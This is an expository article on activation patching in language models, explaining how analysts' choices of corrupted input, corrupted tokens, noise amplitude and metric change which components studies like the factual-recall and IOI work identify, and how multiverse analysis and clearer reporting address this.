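# Analyst choices in activation patching: how they change localization results, and how multiverse analysis and pre-registration address them

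## Activation patching and the choices it leaves to the analyst

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of the intermediate numbers it computes (its activations). They then run it on a second input, overwrite a few activations with the saved ones, and measure how much the output changes. If overwriting one part's activations changes the output a lot, that part carries information that the behaviour depends on.

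Activation patching is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal, such as controlling it. Papers also call activation patching, or close variants of it, causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

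Most patching studies are meant to localize a task, and they produce a list of parts, or a range of layers, that matter for it. That result depends on the network, but also on which second input the analyst picked, which parts they overwrote, how they scored the change, and how large a change had to be to count. Competent analysts make these choices differently. Psychologists and statisticians faced the same kind of problem in the 2010s, and their diagnosis partly applies to patching.

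### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 and the other language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the difference between two logits is much more informative than either logit alone.

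Between the tokens and the logits, the model updates one long vector of numbers for each token position. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. At the start it encodes only the token and its place in the row. Each layer then adds two contributions:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the contribution of attention, and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, but no position can draw on later tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel. Each head gives weight to certain positions ("attends" to them) and copies information from them to the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields the logits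 for the next token.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Both models are old and very small by the standards of 2026, but much of the evidence about patching methods comes from them.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so an experimenter can replace a single term of the sum, such as one head's output, and let the later layers compute as usual.

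### Three runs and one number

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with a pair of landmarks.

1. In the clean run, the model gets the clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right answer is "Paris". The experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets the corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
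3. In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. This might be the MLP output of layer 15 at the last token of the landmark's name. Everything after that point recomputes.

If the patched run now leans towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried something about which landmark the sentence names. To say how far it leans, the experimenter needs a metric. A common one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", taken in the same order in all three runs. The patching effect is the change in that metric, usually as a share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

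$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

For example, suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, a gap of 8. A patch that raises it from −3 to 1 recovers 4 of the 8 points, so its effect is 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome".

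An analyst learns very little from one patch. *PatchLens* (2026), in an explanation for non-experts, notes that research studies sweep across layers, positions and prompt pairs. Patching each attention head in GPT-2 small separately takes 144 runs per prompt pair. Analysts average the results over perhaps several hundred pairs and usually get a heatmap with a few bright cells.

The procedure has hardly changed in three years. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses the same fraction. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) applies the three runs to models that process both images and text, and uses logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda recommend.

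*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients of a practical patching experiment: a clean input, a corrupted input, a site to patch, and a metric. The analyst chooses each one, and the choice of corrupted input affects what the experiment can find, because a patch can only reveal parts whose activations differ between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, whereas patching with activations from an Italian translation traces the language of the prompt and may not affect the parts that recall the city. The analyst can also reverse the procedure by putting corrupted activations into a clean run, which measures a different quantity.

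### Two studies that recur throughout the literature

#### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores facts. They collected 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should be followed by "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), rather than writing a second prompt. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated the procedure ten times per statement with fresh noise. Their metric was the probability of the correct answer, which averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones, leaving a gap of about 18.6 percentage points for patching to recover.

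They then restored clean activations one place at a time. This had a large effect in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model's prediction takes its final form there. A new finding was that it also had a large effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. To see which kind of component was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At that token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. When they held the MLPs at their corrupted values while restoring the residual stream, the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggested that information had to pass through the MLPs above them.

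From this they concluded that middle-layer MLPs, acting at the last token of the subject, recall stored facts about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They then edited single facts by changing the weights of one such MLP. They also repeated the tracing with other noise distributions, with an extra token corrupted, and in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and the results were broadly similar each time. All of these checks used noise for the corruption.

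Meng and colleagues report in an appendix that restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had "generally negligible" effects, so for these components they restored ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window. The MLP peak they report at layer 17 is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

#### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

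*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied a smaller model, GPT-2 small, and sought a full account of how it performs one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

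Their main tool was path patching, a refinement that sends the replaced activation only to selected later components, while the rest of the model receives the original. They took the replacement values from ABC prompts, which fill the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer is correct. They searched first for the heads that directly affect the logits, then for the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

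The result was a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that together produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues sorted its 26 attention heads into seven groups, named by function. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Induction Heads detect the same repetition by another route, using the output of Previous Token Heads. Both the Duplicate Token Heads and the Induction Heads feed into the S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce later attention to the repeated name (the "S" stands for subject). Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the correct name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues found the Backup Name Mover Heads by accident, when they disabled all the Name Movers and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying.

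The researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on ABC prompts, and the remaining circuit still reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit did worse on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently. Removing some of these sets created a gap of as much as 3.09 between the two logit differences, compared with the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The study also leaves the MLPs almost entirely unexamined.

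### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

In 2011 three psychologists reported that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, had 20 students listen either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track and then asked for their dates of birth. After adjustment for the age of the students' fathers, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of .040. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and psychologists by convention treat anything below .05 as significant.)

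Every number in the first report was true, but the report left out that 34 students had taken part, that some had heard a third song, that the experimenters had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants with no rule for when to stop, and that father's age was one of about a dozen things they had asked about. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was .33.

Simmons and colleagues call such open decisions researcher degrees of freedom. Examples are when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare, and which variables to control for. They simulated 15,000 random samples with no real effect. An analyst free to choose between two outcome measures, or to combine them, found at least one significant result in 9.5% of samples, rather than the nominal 5%. Four common kinds of freedom together raised the rate to 61%.

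That simulation describes someone who tries several analyses and reports the one that worked, but many researchers could truthfully say they ran only one. Gelman and Loken (2013) address this case in *The garden of forking paths*, and their argument is the one that matters most for patching. They write a statistical test as $T(y;\varphi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ stands for all the decisions about how to analyse it. Fixing $\varphi$ in advance avoids the problem, while trying many values of $\varphi$ and keeping the best is fishing. The intermediate case is $T(y;\varphi(y))$, in which the analyst runs a single test but would have run a different one had the data looked different.

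Gelman and Loken take their cases from psychology. One study found that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken observe that a pattern in pink alone would also have fit the theory, and the researchers would have explained why pink was the colour to look at. The study counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile. Another study, published in the same journal that year, used days 7 to 14 and left several other days out of the comparison. Such decisions don't feel like choices to the researcher, because at each step the data make one option look obvious. But a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, and with other data the researcher would have chosen a different analysis, so running only one analysis does not make the p-value valid.

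### Where patching fits the pattern and where it departs from it

The ten-layer window of Meng and colleagues is a clear case of $\varphi(y)$. They patched single layers first, found almost no effect, and then widened the patch. If single layers had shown a strong effect, they would probably not have used a window, and their claim about "middle layers" might have been about only one or two of them. They stated their reason openly, and it is a good one. Zhang and Nanda recommend the same procedure, trying single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small, which makes a data-dependent choice part of best practice. The analyst must also choose the window's width. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) applies the same tracing method with a default of five layers.

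The IOI study involved similar choices. Wang and colleagues first disabled heads by setting their output to zero, but the results were noisy, so they switched to average outputs. They took the averages over ABC prompts because averages over ordinary IOI prompts would have kept some information useful for the task, such as the fact that a name repeats. For the Backup Name Mover group, they chose the eight heads with the strongest direct effect after the Name Movers were removed. Choosing six or nine would have been no harder to defend and would have changed the circuit's total of 26 heads.

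The analogy is weaker for p-values, because patching studies seldom test anything against a null hypothesis. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that the usual summary is a point estimate, even when the experimenter monitored or adapted the evaluation as it ran. To avoid judging heatmaps by eye, Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected when its effect lies two standard deviations from the mean effect. That rule compares heads with one another and doesn't measure how often a head would pass it by chance. Meng and colleagues do give 95% confidence intervals, but these only cover how much the averages would vary with a different sample of facts under the same method.

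Flexible choices therefore have no false-positive rate to inflate, and the 61% figure has no direct counterpart. The problem they cause is harder to quantify. "Overwriting head 9.9 with its value from this prompt changes the logit difference by this much" is a fact about a fixed network that anyone can check. The problem arises when an analyst omits the settings and writes "head 9.9 matters for IOI". Two analysts can then make contradictory claims even though both measured correctly.

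New data are also far easier to get. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would be a minor worry with large effects, large samples and little measurement error, and that researchers should pair each exploratory experiment with a confirmatory one where new data are easy to get. They cite a team of psychologists who ran a replication before publishing. The first result implied that the replication had a better than 99% chance of succeeding, but its p-value was .59. In an IOI study, such a replication takes little computing time, because the 15 templates can produce as many new sentences as anyone wants. New prompts are harder to produce for factual recall, because each one needs a fact that the model gets right, and a swapped prompt needs a similar subject with the same number of tokens. Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 such pairs.

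A larger sample only reduces sampling error. If two ways of corrupting a prompt really favour different heads, adding ten thousand prompts will only give a more precise estimate of the disagreement. New sentences from the same 15 templates also share any peculiarities of those templates. The network itself is never new, and anyone who plans an IOI study today has presumably read about the Name Movers. For a similar reason, Gelman and Loken thought it close to meaningless to pre-register an analysis of election data that everyone in their field already knew well.

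The largest difference from psychology is that a patching analyst can go back and try the alternatives, including other experimental designs. A psychologist can reanalyse old data with another control variable, but cannot bring the same students back to the laboratory, unchanged, to hear another song. A model is a file, so it will run on another corrupted prompt exactly as it would have the first time. Some alternatives, such as other metrics, take almost no extra compute once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics for every patch.

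An interpretability researcher can vary one choice while holding the others fixed, and so learn which choices cause results to differ. The social sciences have found this very hard. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, who coded the decisions of many independent research teams after the fact. The elements they identified explained 2.6% of the variance in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. An interpretability researcher can also run every defensible combination of choices and report the full spread of results, as in multiverse analysis.

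Patching experiments are quick to rerun, which makes selective reporting easier. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, in which analysts sweep over a model to find hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, in which they test one. An afternoon of exploration can produce dozens of heatmaps, of which a paper might print four. Those four may be the sharpest even if the analyst didn't intend to mislead anyone.

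Concern about how analysts' choices affect results has grown recently. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable point estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety, now that people propose using these methods for safety audits and regulatory compliance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers how defensible analysis choices affect evidence about circuits.

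### Seven published studies, seven methods

Gelman and Loken answer researchers who insist that their analysis was the only natural one partly by pointing to what their colleagues did on the same subject. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) make this comparison for patching in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They describe any patching experiment by six choices and classify seven well-known studies by those choices.

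Two of the seven are the studies of factual recall and IOI. The other five are Vig and colleagues (2020) on gender bias, Conmy and colleagues (2023) on automated circuit discovery, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) on how a small model completes Python docstrings, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) on how GPT-2 handles "greater than", and Nanda and colleagues (2023) on facts about sports players.

| Study | Parts of the model | What the patch replaces | Replacement value | Token positions | Effect on the clean signal | Set patched |
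|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean run | All | Restores it | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Clean run | Specific | Restores it | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Path (discovery), node (evaluation) | Mean | Specific | Removes it | Everything else |
| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted run | All | Removes it | Everything else |
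| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Clean run | Specific (discovery), all (evaluation) | Restores it | Circuit |
| Hanna, Liu and Variengien | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | All | Removes it | Everything else |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | Specific | Removes it | Everything else |

A node patch changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. An edge patch changes it for only one of those components, and a path patch changes it along chosen routes through the model. The last column shows whether the experimenter patched the suspected components or all the others.

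No two rows are the same, but some are close. Hanna, Liu and Variengien differ from Conmy and colleagues only in patching paths instead of edges, and from Nanda and colleagues only in token positions. Meng and colleagues share no entries with Conmy and colleagues. The two running examples share only the choice of specific token positions and, when Wang and colleagues evaluate their circuit, the choice to patch nodes.

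Miller and colleagues give four examples of how finely to divide the model, three kinds of thing to replace, four replacement values, and two options for each of the other three choices. These combine into 384 procedures, although some make no sense (writing zeros into a corrupted run cannot restore a clean signal). The count excludes the metric, which Miller and colleagues treat separately. Metrics also vary between papers: Meng and colleagues used probability, Wang and colleagues used logit difference, and Conmy and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

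The seven studies had different tasks, which surely explains some of the variety in the table. A question about layers, for example, calls for patching layers. The table shows that respected researchers have made different choices, but not how much their results would have changed had they chosen differently. Measuring that requires holding the task fixed and varying the method. Miller and colleagues did this with three of the published circuits, including the one for IOI, and found the scores "highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes" in how they ablated the model.

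## Choosing the corrupted input

A patch only reveals components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task" (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, 2026). That study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that swaps the symbol of the correct option and one that swaps its content.

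### What each scheme removes and keeps

Gaussian noising, which Meng and colleagues used, adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", it scrambles the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" and leaves those for "is in" unchanged. The method needs no second prompt, so it works for any fact the model gets right. But a noised prompt has no right answer of its own, so an analyst who wants to use logit difference must take the wrong answer from somewhere else. Zhang and Nanda took it from a matching prompt about another subject.

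Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for the same number of similar tokens, so both runs process ordinary sentences. For example, "The Eiffel Tower" becomes "The Colosseum". In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that respond to political leaders in general or make the model answer with a country.

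Equal length matters because a patch copies activations from one position to the same position in the other run. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from damaged inputs, tests four kinds of damage but patches only two, replaced words and misspellings, because deleting words or adding distractors shifts every later token. Even among those two, it drops any example whose two versions differ in token count. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, takes its clean and corrupted inputs from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These differ in length, so the library copies activations only up to the end of the shorter one. This keeps every pair usable, but position 20 of one answer may not correspond to position 20 of the other.

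In the IOI task, ABC corruption replaces all three names. Heimersheim and Nanda list this and other ways to alter an IOI prompt, along with the property that each one traces. The table below adapts their list and adds Gaussian noising. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", but the table shows only its names.

| Corruption | Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What stays |
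|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the second "John" | John, Mary, (noise) | The repetition of "John" | Both candidate names and their positions |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | John, Mary, Mary | The right answer (now "John") and its position | Both candidate names; one name repeats |
| "John" and "Mary" trade places throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The right answer (now "John") | The position of the right answer; one name repeats |
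| New names for the first two | Alice, Bob, John | Both candidate names; no name repeats | The third name |
| ABC | Alice, Bob, Carol | All names; no name repeats | The rest of the sentence |

These corruptions also differ in strength. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, GPT-2 small gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.48 on clean prompts. Adding noise to the second "John" lowered it to 0.13, replacing that token with "Mary" to 0.03, and ABC corruption to 0.0005. Some metrics work poorly with values that close to zero.

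### Noise against replacement

Meng and colleagues located factual recall in middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, and every corruption they tried involved noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with both noise and replacement on their 145 pairs of prompts, using each prompt once as clean and once as corrupted. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL under noise, but the peak was hardly visible under replacement, whether measured by probability or logit difference. The pattern was the same with windows of three and ten layers, and overall the peak was two to five times higher under noise. GPT-2 large showed a similar gap.

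Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the peak under noise is an illusion, and at least part of the gap could arise even if the model works normally with both kinds of corruption. When "The Colosseum" replaces "The Eiffel Tower", every layer outside the patched window still carries information about the Colosseum and pushes the model towards "Rome", so a patch has to outweigh that push. Random noise doesn't push towards any particular city, so the same patch could have a larger effect. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a malfunction caused by the noise, but it does show that the strength of Meng and colleagues' evidence for a few middle layers depends heavily on their choice of noise.

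For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and patched one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. They averaged the effects over 500 prompts and applied their two-standard-deviation rule for detecting heads. Their list of detected heads allows a comparison of the two corruption schemes under three metrics. The last column gives the Jaccard index, the number of heads detected under both schemes divided by the number detected under at least one.

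| Metric | Detected under both schemes | Only under replacement | Only under noise | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | None | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 | 0.44 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The two schemes disagree under every metric, as Zhang and Nanda stress, but the size of the disagreement varies a lot. Under logit difference, the metric they recommend, the schemes differ on one head out of eight. Some of the other differences may also come from heads that scored just below the cut-off and so counted as undetected.

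The one remaining head, 3.0, is a Duplicate Token Head, and the table of corruptions suggests why only noise reveals it. Noise on the second "John" removes the repetition, whereas replacing that name with "Mary" only changes which name repeats. A signal that some name has occurred twice would therefore be the same in both runs under the replacement, and patching it would have no effect. If that is right, the two schemes give different results here because they remove different information, not because of an error in either.

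The disagreement is much larger for the "greater than" task. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the "45" or replaced it with "01", and averaged the results over 300 prompts. When they measured effects by logit difference, the two methods detected ten heads in total but had only three in common, a Jaccard index of 0.30. Zhang and Nanda call the noise results "extremely noisy" and the replacement results reasonable, partly because earlier circuit studies had also found four of the heads that replacement detected. But those studies also used "01" as the replacement, so their agreement is weak evidence that replacement gives more accurate results.

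Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks. Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on simple arithmetic problems. Replacement gave a sharper peak than noise for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, and the two schemes nearly matched for multiplication. An analyst therefore can't correct a result obtained with noise by scaling it down. In a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings, heads 3.0 and 3.6 came out as important under both schemes and all three metrics, while the weaker detections varied. Large effects may well be more consistent across schemes than small ones, though one tiny model is weak evidence for that.

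### Whether noise breaks the model

During training, a language model only processes the embeddings of real tokens. Adding noise of three standard deviations to an embedding usually produces a vector that matches no token, so the later layers may receive out-of-distribution activations, meaning ones unlike any that arise from text. If the model fails to give the right answer because these activations made it malfunction, the failure reveals little about the circuit. The blog post *how to think about activation patching* advises experimenters to keep track of whether they have isolated the circuit or broken performance "for boring reasons like throwing the model off distribution".

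Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of malfunction in the IOI circuit and present three, which they call tentative.

The most often cited result concerns the Name Mover Heads, which gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.58 on 500 clean prompts. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", the heads attended mainly to "John" instead. Under noise, they split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' internal mechanism.

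That reading may be too strong. With the second "John" obscured, nothing in the sentence indicates which name to prefer, so a model working normally might well attend to both about equally. A fairer comparison would replace the second "John" with an unrelated name such as "Alice", which removes the repetition without adding noise. If the Name Movers divided their attention the same way there, the 0.26 and 0.21 would not be evidence of a malfunction.

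Restoring the clean activations of the S-Inhibition Heads should repair the model's output, because these heads largely determine where the Name Movers attend. Zhang and Nanda found that it did when they corrupted the input by replacing tokens, with a patching effect of 1.04. When they used noise instead, the same patch had an effect of only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention didn't return to normal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupted information also reaches the Name Movers by other routes.

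The last piece of evidence is head 0.10, which appears to hurt performance under noise when the metric is probability or KL divergence. On clean prompts, it helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling the repetition. Because it is in the first layer, it reads the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears. An analyst with only the noise results would probably have misdescribed this head.

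All of this evidence comes from one small model and one task, but later work has studied the problem for interventions in general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines many methods and finds that they often push a model's internal representations away from the natural distribution. The shift can be harmless if the model treats the unnatural activation like a natural one. It can be pernicious if it activates pathways that play no part in normal processing and so seems to confirm a false hypothesis. Distance from the natural distribution doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds test cases by giving a real model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Researchers then know which interventions are pernicious and can score methods of detecting them.

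In some experiments the shift is small. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures it in Google's Gemma 3 for patching, adding noise, and steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations). The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Across 3,000 ordinary trials, activations at the same positions varied about as much. The shift was also similar at every position, but the interventions affected the output at only one, which counts against general disruption as the cause. These results are reassuring about that experiment, but cosine similarity is a blunt measure here because even two unrelated trials usually scored above 0.997. An activation could therefore be quite unusual for the model and still score above 0.99.

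### Which tokens to corrupt

An experimenter can corrupt any of the three names in an IOI prompt. The second "John" is an obvious choice because it indicates which name the model should avoid. But in Zhang and Nanda's experiments, patching with that token corrupted missed at least two of the three Name Movers, 9.6 and 10.0, under both schemes and all three metrics. Those heads write the answer to the output, so a circuit without them would be clearly incomplete.

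Zhang and Nanda then left the second "John" unchanged and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", either with noise or by replacing them with two unrelated names. Five of the six combinations of scheme and metric now detected all three Name Movers, while replacement scored by probability detected only head 9.9. Logit difference also detected the two Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10. No other heads appeared, not even the S-Inhibition Heads, which had been prominent in the earlier experiment.

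The structure of the circuit explains most of this. When the corrupted prompt is "John, Mary, Mary", both candidate names are still present, but the correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Patching then highlights the heads that detect which name repeats. When the corrupted prompt is "Alice, Bob, John", the original candidates are missing. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head may change where the Name Movers attend, but they can only copy "Alice" or "Bob" from those positions, so the logits of "Mary" and "John" hardly change. Restoring a Name Mover's output directly raises the logit of "Mary".

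On this task, the choice of tokens to corrupt affected the results more than the corruption method did. Under logit difference with replacement, the lists for the two choices of token shared three of the nine heads that appeared in either list, a Jaccard index of 0.33. Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" gave the same five heads with noise as with replacement.

A formula in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* makes the underlying point precise. The importance of a component $e$ across a whole task is the average

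$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x_{\text{corr}})\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\right]$$

Here $S$ is the patching effect for one clean prompt $x$ and one corrupted prompt $x_{\text{corr}}$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the analyst draws such pairs. $\mathcal{D}$ depends on how the prompts are corrupted, so an analyst who corrupts different tokens estimates a different $\mu_e$.

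Which heads process the repetition and which heads carry the names are both reasonable questions about IOI, and getting different answers to them is not a failure to replicate. Adding noise to a token and replacing that token are closer to alternative methods for answering the same question, although head 3.0 shows that even these can differ in what they remove.

### How much noise to add

Gaussian noising requires choosing the amplitude of the noise, a choice that replacement doesn't involve. Meng and colleagues found that the amplitude had to be large. With noise of one standard deviation instead of three, the model lost so little accuracy that a patch had hardly anything to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that noise only slightly weaker than usual can leave the model able to recover the right completion.

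*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests a wider range in GPT-2 small, with nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. At each amplitude, the researchers extracted circuits repeatedly and computed the Jaccard index for pairs of circuits. The relative spread of that index (its standard deviation divided by its mean) peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs overlapped much more than others. The components identified as important also changed as the noise grew, and the study concludes that the circuit depends on the strength of the perturbation.

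The value of 0.2 is approximate because the neighbouring amplitudes in the sweep were 0.1 and 0.5. It is also specific to GPT-2 small and to the fast approximation of patching that the researchers used instead of the exact procedure. They give the amplitude as a plain number, so comparing it with the three-standard-deviation convention requires measuring the standard deviation of the model's embeddings.

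Studies apply that convention differently. Meng and colleagues measured the standard deviation over the tokens in a body of text. For two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they set the noise to 0.025 and 0.03 to match the size of those models' embeddings. Later studies use the standard deviation of the whole embedding matrix, or of the subject tokens alone. Common and rare tokens can have quite different embeddings, so three standard deviations may be a different amount of noise in the same model, depending on which tokens are measured.

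### Larger and newer models

Zhang and Nanda's comparison stops at 6 billion parameters. Researchers have since traced facts in larger and quite different models, but with noise alone.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies three-standard-deviation noise to four masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than always adding the next one. All four show an MLP site at the last subject token in the early to middle layers and an attention site near the output, much as GPT-2 XL did. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one architecture, but it doesn't show whether the pattern would survive a change of corruption, which was the weak point of the original result.

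In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of noise on Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Each layer of these mixture-of-experts models sends a token to a few of many small networks called experts. For the logit difference, the researchers took the wrong answer from their dataset, which lists a false answer for every fact ("Milan" for a road in Virginia). The main pattern held when they varied the amount of noise.

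Lu and colleagues drew the noise only once per fact, whereas Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws. The same draw also helped determine which facts entered the study, since the filters required a sufficient response to noise as well as single-token answers. To collect 256 usable facts, Lu and colleagues had to go through 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. A fact was more likely to be included if its draw happened to be unusually disruptive, so the measured effects may be somewhat larger than a fresh draw would give.

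Studies of reasoning tend to use replacement. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of logic problems that have the same format and length but differ in a fact or a rule, so that the model should select a different token at the step under study. Such pairs are easy to generate for synthetic problems but harder to construct from naturally occurring facts, which is probably one reason why noise persists in research on factual recall.

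### Choosing a scheme and reporting it

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, and noise when no similar tokens of the right length exist. The evidence supports this as a default. Replacement gives both runs ordinary text and supplies a natural wrong answer, and the failed repair of the S-Inhibition Heads is a reason to be cautious about noise. But the recommendation doesn't specify which replacement to use, and in IOI that choice had a larger effect than the choice between replacement and noise.

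It helps to decide first what property the patch should trace, then to write a prompt that changes that property and as little else as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda advise such narrow changes for exploration because they show what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they advise using a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle. ABC corruption suits that purpose. When a prompt has several key tokens, Zhang and Nanda suggest corrupting different ones in turn, which would have revealed both the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers.

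A benchmark can also fix the corrupted input for everyone who uses it. MIB, the benchmark used in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), supplies one for each sample. This makes methods comparable, but it can't show how their results would change under another corruption. Analysts also still have to make the other choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, two randomly drawn analyses of the same task reached different conclusions 73% of the time, and fixing the corruption only reduced this to 71%.

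A reader can judge a patching result only if the report of it includes these details:

- several complete pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, with the corrupted tokens marked
- the property that the corruption changes, stated in the claim itself ("heads that carry the repeated name", not "heads for IOI")
- the value of the metric in the clean and the corrupted run, which shows how much there was to restore
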